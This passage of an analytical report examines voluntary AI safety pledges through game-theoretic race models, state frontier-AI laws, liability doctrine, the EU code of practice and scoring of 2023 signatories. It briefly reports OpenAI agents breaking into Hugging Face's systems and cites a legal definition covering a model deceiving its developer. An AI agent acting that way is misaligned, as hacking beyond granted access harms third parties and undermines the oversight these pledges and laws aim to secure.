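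A voluntary programme's name is valuable to its members because customers, investors and regulators who want to reward careful firms often can't tell which ones they are. But this also means that firms can benefit from signing without keeping their commitments. *Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) calls joining a programme and then neglecting its obligations "shirking", and lists outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as three ways to curb it.

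Suppose that the good name is worth 8, enough for all ten companies to sign. If they all comply, each gets 20 plus 8, or 28. If one of them secretly ignores the promise, it gets 27 plus 8, or 35. The reward has brought every company in, but it has no effect on what they do afterwards, because honest and empty signatories receive the same amount. The temptation is still 7. Compliance pays only if

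chance of detection × penalty ≥ 7

If a company that cheats has a one in ten chance of being caught, the penalty must be at least 70 to deter cheating, which is two and a half times the 28 that each company gets when everyone complies. If the chance is one in two, a penalty of 14 is enough. If the club can only expel a company that cheats, the penalty is the loss of a reputation worth 8, and the chance of detection must be at least 87.5%. Such a club therefore needs either very good auditors or a very valuable reputation.

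Barrett thought the main difficulty with countries was getting them to join. In his model, a threat strong enough to stop members from leaving also stops them from cheating, because cheating harms the other members no more than leaving does. But he assumed that everyone could see what everyone else was doing. That assumption fits AI companies poorly, because they do much of their safety work in private.

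*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the 2023 White House commitments and the Seoul commitments as relying on self-reporting without external verification. Wang and colleagues could score companies only on what the companies had made public. If outsiders have only that information, they probably have little chance of detecting what a company does internally.

The independent auditor in the 2026 accord could raise the chance of a penalty, but one is unlikely if the auditor's findings stay with the board. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly argues that several of the formal statements companies make about following a practice mean little unless a trusted third party verifies them.

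Journalists and users can also do some of the checking. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) models a "commentariat" that investigates developers' claims, and *Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who decide how often to monitor an AI system's outputs. In the second model, weak punishment can let unsafe developers persist or even dominate. Users can learn a lot from what a product does, but they can't see whether its developer has protected the AI system's weights.

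Some signatories may also fail without meaning to cheat. Potoski and Prakash point out that small firms sometimes join a programme because a customer insists, then lack the staff or knowledge to meet its terms. Training or a shared testing service might help these firms comply, but a larger fine would do little.

### What the numbers leave out

The ten companies are identical, unlike real AI companies. Restraint by the developer of the most capable model might benefit everyone far more than restraint by a firm that sells an office assistant. A club of four could therefore do a lot of good or almost none, depending on which four join.

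The example also assumes that costs and benefits are fixed. If a norm takes hold, engineers may expect outside testing and customers may ask for it, which would reduce the net cost of restraint. Once that cost fell below 3, each company would hold back out of self-interest and have no temptation to free-ride. The theories of norms and free-riding can both be right, but about different stages or promises.

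Companies that join may not get the reputational reward either. Potoski and Prakash observe that customers can free-ride too, by leaving it to others to pay more for responsible products. Audiences may also punish a company for staying out without rewarding it for joining. In the example, such punishment could fill the club as well as a reward would, but with companies that wanted only to avoid trouble.

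Finally, Barrett was writing about countries, which no court can force to cooperate. He warned against applying his results carelessly to firms, because firms can sign contracts that courts will enforce if their cooperation is legal. AI companies could in principle bind one another this way, but a voluntary commitment is by definition not binding.

### Promises in a race between two teams

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which breaking a promise carries a penalty. Two teams race to develop a powerful AI system. In each round, a team works either safely, which costs money, or unsafely, which is free and faster. The first team to finish wins a large prize, which the teams share if they finish together. A team that works unsafely may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

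If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, safe development is better for the two teams together whenever the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But teams that copy whatever succeeds settle on safe work only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3s). In the main runs, s is 1.5, so these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. In the dilemma zone between them, both teams would be better off working safely but tend not to. Below 33%, unsafe work is better for the teams collectively, so a rule that punished it would do harm by the model's measure.

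Before the race, the teams can promise each other to work safely, and the promise takes effect only if both agree. There are five strategies:

- promise, keep the promise and never punish a cheat;
- promise, keep the promise and punish a partner that cheats;
- promise and cheat;
- refuse to promise but work safely anyway;
- refuse to promise and work unsafely.

A team using either of the first two strategies works unsafely if its partner refuses to promise. Punishment slows both the cheat and the punisher. In a second version, an outside institution can punish only teams that have broken a promise. Over time, teams tend to imitate the more successful strategies.

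In the lower part of the dilemma zone, teams that kept their promises and punished cheats came to dominate. At higher levels of risk, most teams worked safely without promising anything, and at low levels most openly refused to promise and took risks. Allowing promises improved safety in the dilemma zone compared with punishment alone, especially when punishment was inefficient, although some teams that promised and cheated then survived. The version with an outside institution gave similar results, but they were weaker in the dilemma zone when the penalty was smaller.

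The model therefore supports voluntary commitments only if they carry sanctions. In the model, a team that refuses to commit can't exploit a partner's restraint, because the partner stops holding back. Published accounts of the White House pledges mention no clause that releases a signatory when a rival stays out, so non-signers could continue to benefit from signatories' restraint.

Han and colleagues left promises among larger groups to future work, so their results can't show how many companies would join an open pledge. In their model, signing doesn't improve a team's reputation, and a team always knows when its partner has cheated. A disaster ruins only the team that took the risk and does no damage to careful rivals or the public, which removes much of the reason for wanting others to be careful.

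### What newer models add

Several 2026 models fill some of these gaps. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to larger groups, but a disaster in its model still wipes out only the earnings of the company that took risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' choices depended on their opponent's last move and on the state of the race. If real companies behave this way, trailing firms, which include many later signatories, will find restraint hardest to maintain.

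*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two firms in which a disaster would end both firms' profits. The danger begins when the more advanced firm's capabilities get ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, the firms may race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, racing at full speed regardless is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would do better by changing course.

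This result is the most favorable to voluntary restraint in any of these models, because neither firm needs a government to punish the other. In the ten-company example, it corresponds to a company whose own restraint is worth more to it than the 10 it gives up. But the model has only two firms, and each can see what the other is doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, restraint became harder to sustain, since a firm that abandoned it could build a lead before its rival responded.

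*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies as AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. Each company gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. The transition takes 18 months when the companies race and would take 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. In the main scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75% with racing and 4.1% under the common rule. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, and depend heavily on the assumptions.

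Gan also applied the model to the 2026 accord. The accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so each company gains as much as before from speeding up. Even if every company had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety research, the probability of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. When one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow only part of the way. This counts against a small, strict club, which may lose much of the benefit if it leaves out a leading developer.

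### Open entry with a weak text, or strict entry with audits

These arguments imply that the designer of a pledge must choose between a text that requires little and is open to anyone, and a demanding one open only to companies that pass an entry test, with audits and expulsion for those that fall short. In *Government Clubs*, Coglianese and Nash describe the tension between attracting members and upholding standards as inherent in all clubs.

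In the ten-company example, a strict club of four that actually comply produces a total benefit of 80, counting what outsiders receive. Suppose an open pledge requires only a fraction of that restraint, and costs and benefits shrink in proportion. If all ten companies comply, the total benefit is 100 when the pledge requires half the restraint and 20 when it requires a tenth. The open pledge does better than the strict one only if it requires more than two-fifths of the full restraint and everyone complies.

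A weaker commitment is also easier to enforce. If companies accept two-fifths of the full restraint, the temptation to cheat falls from 7 to 2.8, so a smaller penalty or fewer inspections will deter cheating. This is a fair argument for starting modestly, but only if there is some penalty. Without one, even a small temptation would lead a self-interested company to cheat.

According to Potoski and Prakash, each new member makes a programme better known, which raises the value of belonging. But if every company belongs, membership no longer identifies the careful ones. The last few companies may therefore have the least to gain from joining, although in the example they need just as much persuading as the fifth company.

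Strict entry has a practical advantage when there are few companies to watch. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that violations of an agreement are easier to observe when the number of labs is small, though the costs of setting up and verifying each deal remain. But a strict programme may attract only companies that already met its standards. Potoski and Prakash would count such a programme as a failure if membership changed nothing, and they suggest that one that recruits and improves poor performers may achieve more.

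Membership levels would be a compromise between the two designs. LEED, a certification programme for buildings, has four levels, from Certified up to Platinum. An AI pledge could similarly let any company sign a basic text and reserve a higher level for those that pass an outside audit. This would work only if buyers and journalists paid attention to the level, since otherwise a company could sign the basic text and advertise itself as a member.

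### Starting weak and tightening later

Supporters of open membership can reply that a weak pledge can be strengthened later. Loose terms draw companies in, and the companies can agree on stricter ones once they are used to working together. Potoski and Prakash allow that a programme firms set up to head off regulation may grow into a more serious one.

Some standards and agreements have become stricter after they began. Environmental groups attacked the American forestry industry's Sustainable Forestry Initiative as too lenient, and the industry tightened its standards in response. In 1990, the countries in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, agreed to phase out 20 substances by the end of the century. The revised treaty included a fund to help poorer members with their costs and banned trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined.

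The Montreal Protocol is an unusually favourable case, though. According to FAO, an American government study estimated that acting entirely alone would bring the United States benefits of about $1,373 billion, against costs of $21 billion, so the country had good reason to ban the chemicals whatever anyone else did. Few AI companies would say they had good reason to delay their best model regardless of what their competitors did.

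Whether a pledge becomes stricter depends partly on who can vote. Suppose six of the ten signatories comply and four don't, and someone proposes audits that would force all ten to comply. Leaving aside the reputational reward, each of the four currently gets a payoff of 18 and would get 20 under the audits. Even these four should vote for the audits, as long as they expect them to work and nobody to quit.

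But if complying would cost each of those four companies 25 instead of 10, perhaps because they are small and have no safety staff, they would get only 5 under the audits and would vote against them. The other six could outvote them under simple majority rule, but if a change needed three-quarters of the votes, any three members could block it. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes technical standards, requires approval from three-quarters of all voting members, as well as two-thirds of those who took part in drafting. Potoski and Prakash recommend such rules as a protection against surprise changes, but the rules that prevent members from quietly weakening a text also make it just as hard to strengthen.

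A pledge is more likely to tighten if its strictest members can set the terms without everyone's consent, or if someone helps the weaker members pay, as the Montreal fund did. Outside pressure also helps, particularly when companies would otherwise face a law they like even less. Tightening is less likely if members can leave without losing anything, or if they have already received most of the good publicity before the harder terms come up.

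Announcing the stricter terms in advance would show that the sponsors are serious, but it would also give cautious companies a reason not to join, and an open pledge could lose some of the members that its weak text was supposed to attract. Potoski and Prakash note that firms may stay away from a programme if they fear that its sponsors will raise the requirements once leaving has become difficult.

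When new companies joined the 2023 commitments, the text became broader in scope but looser in places. The 2026 accord could avoid that loosening, since no reported term gives later signatories a vote. If the six signatories use their planned meetings to settle what an outside audit must include before anyone else signs, weaker companies will be unable to weaken that requirement. But those companies will also have no say in a standard written by their largest competitors, which was Menaldo's complaint about the first White House pledge.

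## The case that only law, courts and buyers can bind companies that never signed

A company outside the 2026 accord can ignore its audits, however strict the six signatories make them. Some people who welcomed the first White House pledge in 2023 already worried about this, and valued the promises mainly as a step towards rules that would apply to everyone.

*Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) collected reactions from researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, three days after the 2023 signing. Paul Scharre, the center's executive vice president, called the promises "a valuable first step" but said they "must lead towards future binding regulations". His colleague Tim Fist thought the seven signatures were significant because few other companies had the expertise and computers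 to build a frontier model. But he thought it would be nearly impossible to get promises from every relevant company for narrower AI systems, which far more companies can make.

Scharre also pointed to people whom no company's pledge could bind. Within a day of Meta releasing its Llama 2 model for public download, somebody who had made no promise to the White House posted a version without the safeguards.

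Scharre had seen voluntary promises as a useful beginning, but Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, did not include them among the remedies he named after the 2026 accord. In a comment to NPR that Duball quotes, Pascal described "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers as the only way to reduce the harm AI does to Americans.

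### The worry about legislating too early

Opponents of legislation reply that nobody has yet settled what good practice is. If a legislature writes today's safety tests into law, companies may have to keep running them after researchers find better ones, and amending a statute can take years. The companies and the White House wrote the 2026 accord in about a week and could presumably revise it as quickly.

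House Speaker Mike Johnson made a similar point on the day of the accord. According to Duball, he told reporters that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in a report by the House's own AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". President Trump still opposed federal legislation. Two weeks earlier, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) had described how technology executives' increasingly urgent warnings met political intransigence in Washington.

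A law doesn't have to set the detailed rules itself. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) proposes that Congress let agencies set standards, partly by selecting the best practices from industry commitments, and then hold companies to them. Companies that sign a pledge would then, in effect, be testing rules that could later bind companies that didn't sign.

### How some of the promises became law

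The first attempt to bind companies that had not signed came in October 2023, three months after the first signing, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require companies developing the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and the results of red-team tests, whether or not they had signed the commitments. The White House said the order built on earlier work that included the promises of fifteen companies. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

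Three states have since passed laws on frontier models, all using the same two thresholds. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
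| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a document that explains how they look for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. Frontier developers of any size must publish a report with each new frontier model, and large ones must include summaries of their risk assessments.

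Parts of California's law closely resemble the 2023 commitments. The reports are much like those the companies promised in their sixth commitment, and the framework has to explain how a company protects unreleased model weights, which was the subject of the third. But the law doesn't require companies to mark AI-generated images, study bias or help cure cancer, and the least specific of the 2023 promises were probably too vague to enforce.

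A law's resemblance to a pledge doesn't by itself show that legislators took the idea from the pledge. Legislators and the people who drafted the pledge might both have taken it from the same researchers, or from what companies were already doing. The evidence of a connection varies from state to state.

New York is the most direct example. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, said in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the bill largely sought to replicate promises companies had made to the Biden administration and at the 2024 Seoul summit, such as safety plans and red-teaming. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes him as saying that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". The bill's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, gave the same account in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*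 (2025), which noted that many major companies had promised safety plans but no law required them.

California's legislators cited industry practice in the opening findings of SB 53 but didn't name a pledge. They wrote that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Companies promised to publish frameworks at Seoul, but this was not one of the eight commitments they made at the White House. SB 53 clearly drew on a practice that companies had started voluntarily, but its text doesn't show that the White House commitments played any part.

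SB 53 also grew out of a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. His veto led to an expert working group, whose report emphasised whistleblower protection and alignment with leading safety practices. Unlike the White House commitments, SB 53 protects whistleblowers.

In Illinois, the link to voluntary commitments is indirect. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the state's law as modelled substantially on the other two. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no findings section and doesn't mention voluntary promises.

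The audit required by Illinois closely resembles the outside audit in the 2026 accord, but Illinois can't have copied it, because Governor JB Pritzker signed the law in early July, almost three months before the accord. Some of the accord's signatories were probably promising an audit that they would soon have had to buy anyway. Illinois also requires a company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, which the accord apparently doesn't.

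### What changed on the way into law

Bores said of the companies, "We're holding them to even less than what they promised", and the bill became weaker after that. An amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. However, one episode could involve several violations, and a lawsuit by a state attorney general is bad publicity.

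Smaller frontier developers may face no fine. SB 53 requires them to publish reports, disclose serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its section on civil penalties covers only large developers. The earlier Illinois text has the same gap.

The laws also define a serious incident narrowly. In California, it generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Under that definition, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' 2026 break-in to Hugging Face's systems. The accord's promise that models won't hack other systems fits the incident much better, but there is no penalty for breaking that promise.

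The commitments that companies signed in 2023 last only until similar regulations take effect. Since January 2026, a signatory could argue that SB 53 is such a regulation and frees it from its promises to mark images and reward people who report flaws, even though SB 53 requires neither. A state law may not count, and the issues SB 53 covers only partly overlap with those in the commitments. But a narrow law could in principle give signatories an excuse to do less.

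IBM and Meta both signed the 2023 commitments, but they are also members of the AI Alliance, which opposed turning those promises into law. IAPP reports that the group told New York's legislative leaders the RAISE Act would create "layers of busy work". The letter doesn't prove that either company objected to every part of the bill, but it suggests that a longer list of signatories needn't mean more support for legislation.

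### Whether the laws still catch the leading models

In its AI Alliance statement, the group also predicted that the compute threshold would become outdated. As methods improve, developers can build a more powerful model with fewer calculations, so that number is a poor guide to risk. The group concluded that the RAISE Act was obsolete before the vote.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since provided evidence for part of this criticism. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.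 The figure would be weak evidence without that stage, because the state laws count it. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold, since Kaplan said only "most".

That exception matters because a single model is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and three others with 6 × 10^25 each. It must publish a framework, as well as a report when it releases the first model. It does not have to publish a report on the other three, even if one of them is the most capable model in the world.

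Suppose a rival with the same revenue never uses more than 9 × 10^25 operations on any model. It isn't a frontier developer, so it needs neither a framework nor reports. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations one year would take about 6.7 × 10^25 the next, and new models as dangerous as those the legislators had in mind would fall below the threshold.

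Estimates of how many companies the laws cover are uncertain. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number under SB 53 at about five to eight, but also says that no existing model meets the threshold. Both claims could be true only if those companies had begun training such models but had not finished any.

California's procedure for updating the definitions is slow. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, but they take effect only if the legislature passes them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change which developers the law covered, but legislators removed that power, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

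The worry about legislating too early is half right. The three states left safety practices flexible, since each company writes its own framework and must review it at least once a year, but they wrote into law a fixed test for which companies need one. Even when that test works as intended, it leaves out most companies that never signed a pledge. California's legislators wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", whereas the September 2023 commitments tried to include those companies by measuring each against its own best model.

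### Why breaking a promise can be riskier than never making one

Older laws can apply to AI companies too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, it looks for a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions.

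Suppose two companies sell similar models, and neither has ever paid for an outside test. One has signed a pledge and advertises that independent experts check its models. The other has made no claims about safety. The first may have deceived its customers, but the second probably hasn't, although its model is no safer, because a deception claim depends on a gap between what a company led people to believe and what it did.

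A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to run the tests but not sign, or to sign only a text full of words like "intend". This could mostly put off the more conscientious companies, because a company that doesn't take the promise seriously may not ask a lawyer. In practice, the legal risk of signing is limited. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order instead, and the company faces fines if it breaks that order. A promise about board committees may also matter too little to customers to count as deception. When President Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, and Duball noted that he left out the FTC.

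The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which need not involve a promise. It has to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a federal appeals court let the agency use this power against a hotel chain over poor data security. An AI company that had signed nothing could face a similar claim, but the agency would have to prove the injury, which is harder than comparing a promise with the facts.

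Under SB 53, large frontier developers can no longer protect themselves by staying silent. The law requires each of them to publish a framework and penalises any that fails to follow it or misleads people about whether it does. But a developer can still write a framework that commits it to little, and the law excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

### How common practice becomes evidence of carelessness

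Negligence law comes closest to letting later signatories create a standard for every company. To win a negligence case, an injured person generally has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would have, and caused the injury as a result. Courts treat usual industry practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive either way.

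The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed forecasts that would have warned them to take shelter. The trial judge found that almost all such tugs had radios. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand disagreed, finding that only one line supplied them, but he still held the tugs responsible. He wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device, and that courts must have the last word on which precautions are required.

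Applied to AI pledges, the case means that a company can't defend itself just by showing that nobody else hires outside testers. A plaintiff doesn't need a long list of signatories either, since one company's example was enough to show Hand that radios were available and practical. More signatories would still make a plaintiff's case easier to win.

Later joiners might still help a plaintiff more than the first signatories do. Suppose a company with 200 employees sells an AI agent that sends a customer's money to the wrong accounts, and no outsider had tested the agent. The company argues that only the largest companies can afford outside tests. If only Google and OpenAI pay for them, a jury may well agree. The argument is much weaker if ten companies of about the same size as the defendant also pay for tests, at $100,000 each. The plaintiff would still have to show that a test would probably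 have found the fault. In a 1932 case, a tug captain's testimony that he would have taken shelter helped to establish a similar causal link.

Those ten companies matter because they run the tests. If they had signed a pledge and done nothing, the defendant could call them as witnesses to show that careful companies manage without outside testers. A later signatory that ignores its promise may therefore make it harder to hold non-signers responsible. A signature alone still has some value, because it shows that people in the industry knew about the risk and thought the precaution feasible.

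California's legislature may also have helped plaintiffs by finding that safety frameworks are an industry best practice. A lawyer could quote that finding, though a small company would answer that it was about "major" developers.

Courts have shown little sign so far of applying this reasoning to AI commitments. On the day of the accord, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, and the law firm Gerstein Harrow sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. The group's position is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The claim rests on California's law against unauthorised access to computers and a new law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI calls the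 suit "completely without merit".

That claim doesn't depend on what other AI companies do or on what OpenAI promised. If it succeeds, it will apply equally to companies that never signed a pledge, and show that courts can bind them without one.

An earlier case came closer to the question of reasonable care. A mother sued Character Technologies, a chatbot company, after her son's suicide, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her negligence claim and others go ahead. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what a careful chatbot company would have done.

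### Europe's voluntary code with a law behind it

The European Union has tied a voluntary text to a law more closely than any American government has. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. Companies with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can change the European threshold without a new act.

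The general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, has three chapters on how to meet these duties, covering transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply, and the Commission has promised them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

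A non-signer has to show that it complies by "alternative adequate means". In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the company could do this by comparing its measures with those in the code and explaining the gaps. The Commission also warns that non-signers may receive more requests for information. So a company can refuse the code and still measure itself against it, which is about as close as a voluntary text has come to being a standard that non-signers must meet.

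Meta refused to sign the code, and its head of global affairs complained that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies are still bound by the law, and xAI must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

The Commission's power to fine companies over these duties began on 2 August 2026, though models on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, far more than the $1 million or $3 million per violation in the American state laws. The burden of refusing to sign will depend on how much evidence the Commission accepts as adequate.

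The code's force depends little on how many companies sign it. Meta would have the same legal duties if every other company had refused too. But other legislators can use a working code as evidence that rules are practical. In the New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, the sponsors of the RAISE Act called the news from Europe "a clear sign: this can be done". A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly went further by proposing to accept a company's agreement to the EU's safety requirements as one way to meet some of the bill's own requirements.

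### Making promises a condition of purchase

A large customer can bind a company without a new law or a court case over negligence. It can refuse to buy until the company accepts certain terms, then sue if the company breaks them. A government could require all its AI suppliers to follow the practices in the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which didn't sign it, would then have to follow those practices to sell AI to that government.

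There is no well-known example of a government or large company requiring suppliers to have joined either White House pledge. But the federal government has set other conditions. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral by the administration's standards, and to write those requirements into contracts. They apply to any company selling a language model to an agency, whether or not it has signed a pledge. An administration could require safety audits in the same way.

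Buyers can also loosen standards. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer, so such a contract could override some of the law's requirements.

Private buyers may act sooner, perhaps by writing the startup AIUC's audit framework into their contracts. But a buyer that demands an audit cares whether the supplier has had one, and it would learn very little from a signature on an accord without published results. Suppliers that sell only to consumers, or give their models away, would face none of this pressure.

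### The reasons legislators and judges give

Legislatures, courts and buyers can all bind a company that never signed, but their reasons may be unrelated to how many companies did. A legislature can act because of an accident, and a judge can rely on a law against hacking. Showing that later signatories helped create a binding standard would require some record that a decision-maker took them into account.

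In their findings, California's legislators gave two reasons for their law, that the major developers had adopted safety frameworks and that some developers still fell short. They didn't mention how many companies had signed any pledge. In New York, Bores argued that a law was needed because companies had broken their promises, saying their behaviour "didn't add up to those commitments". More signatures from companies that also broke their promises would have strengthened his case.

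The three state laws leave one way for wide adoption to matter in future, because each requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". As more companies adopt a practice, it becomes harder to deny a consensus, and large developers may have to address the practice in their frameworks even if the law doesn't change. If an attorney general challenged a framework for ignoring outside testing, and cited the companies that had adopted such testing since 2023, the companies that joined later would have changed what the law required of another company. A judge could do the same in a negligence case by writing that a company should have hired testers because most firms of its size already had.

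Wide adoption could also make binding legislation less likely. A legislator who opposes a bill can point to a long list of signatories and argue that the industry has already solved the problem. If committees began to cite that argument in their reports as a reason for voting bills down, each new signature would help keep non-signers free of any obligation.

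## Whether later joiners keep the promises as well as the first signatories

The value of recruiting more signatories depends on what they do after signing. A company that signs and then does nothing gives a court no example of careful practice and a buyer no reason to trust it. The best evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored all sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments. The first signatories did much better than the later joiners, but they also differed in several other ways that could explain the gap.

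### How the sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company's own staff red-team its models and whether it reports their limitations. A company earned a point if documents it had released by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. Leaks, news reports and outside analyses didn't count. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship, or at its main AI product if it generally didn't build models.

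Two of the four authors separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and all four settled the rest through discussion. Two people who ticked half the boxes at random would agree about half the time, so the agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds. The authors blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

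| Signed | Score of each company | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3%, Anthropic 80.0%, Google 76.7%, Microsoft 73.3%, Amazon 66.7%, Meta 66.7%, Inflection 36.7% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3%, Nvidia 50.0%, Salesforce 50.0%, Palantir 46.7%, Cohere 43.3%, Scale AI 40.0%, Adobe 36.7%, Stability AI 36.7% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3% | 13.3% |

These figures come from the paper's indicator-by-indicator scores, which don't always match its main text. In the text, the September group averages 42.5% and Palantir scores 36.7%. The detailed scores are higher mainly because they include three points that Palantir received for protecting model weights because it isn't a frontier developer. Those points also explain why the average for weight security is 17% in the text and 23% in the detailed scores. Three first signatories score higher in the text than in the detailed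 results, Microsoft by 10 percentage points and Anthropic and Google by about 3 each. Scale AI has 12 points in the detailed scores but 11 in the appendix that justifies them, and using 11 would lower the September average to 44.2%. None of these discrepancies changes the order of the three groups.

### Where the later joiners fell behind

Averaging the same scores by commitment shows that the gap is much wider for some promises than for others.

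| Commitment | First seven companies | Eight that joined in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% |
| Sharing information | 75% | 38% |
| Protecting model weights | 38% | 13% |
| Rewarding people who report flaws | 71% | 6% |
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 100% | 97% |
| Publishing reports | 76% | 61% |
| Research on societal risks | 71% | 41% |
| Helping with society's great challenges | 43% | 33% |

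The later joiners scored nearly as well as the first signatories on marking sound and images, mostly because Wang and colleagues gave full points to any company whose flagship model produced neither. Six of the eight later joiners got all four points this way, compared with two of the seven first signatories. Across all the promises, the later joiners received a quarter of their points for promises that didn't apply to them, compared with about 6% for the first signatories. If only the promises that applied to each company count, the first signatories average 67.1% and the later joiners 37.5%, and the gap grows from 24.5 percentage points to 29.6.

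In their public reports, all eight later joiners described what their models or products could do and what customers must not use them for. This is close to ordinary product documentation, and most companies would probably publish it without a pledge because customers need to know what a product does before they buy it. None of the eight published tests for severe dangers that met the study's criteria, whereas five of the first seven signatories did.

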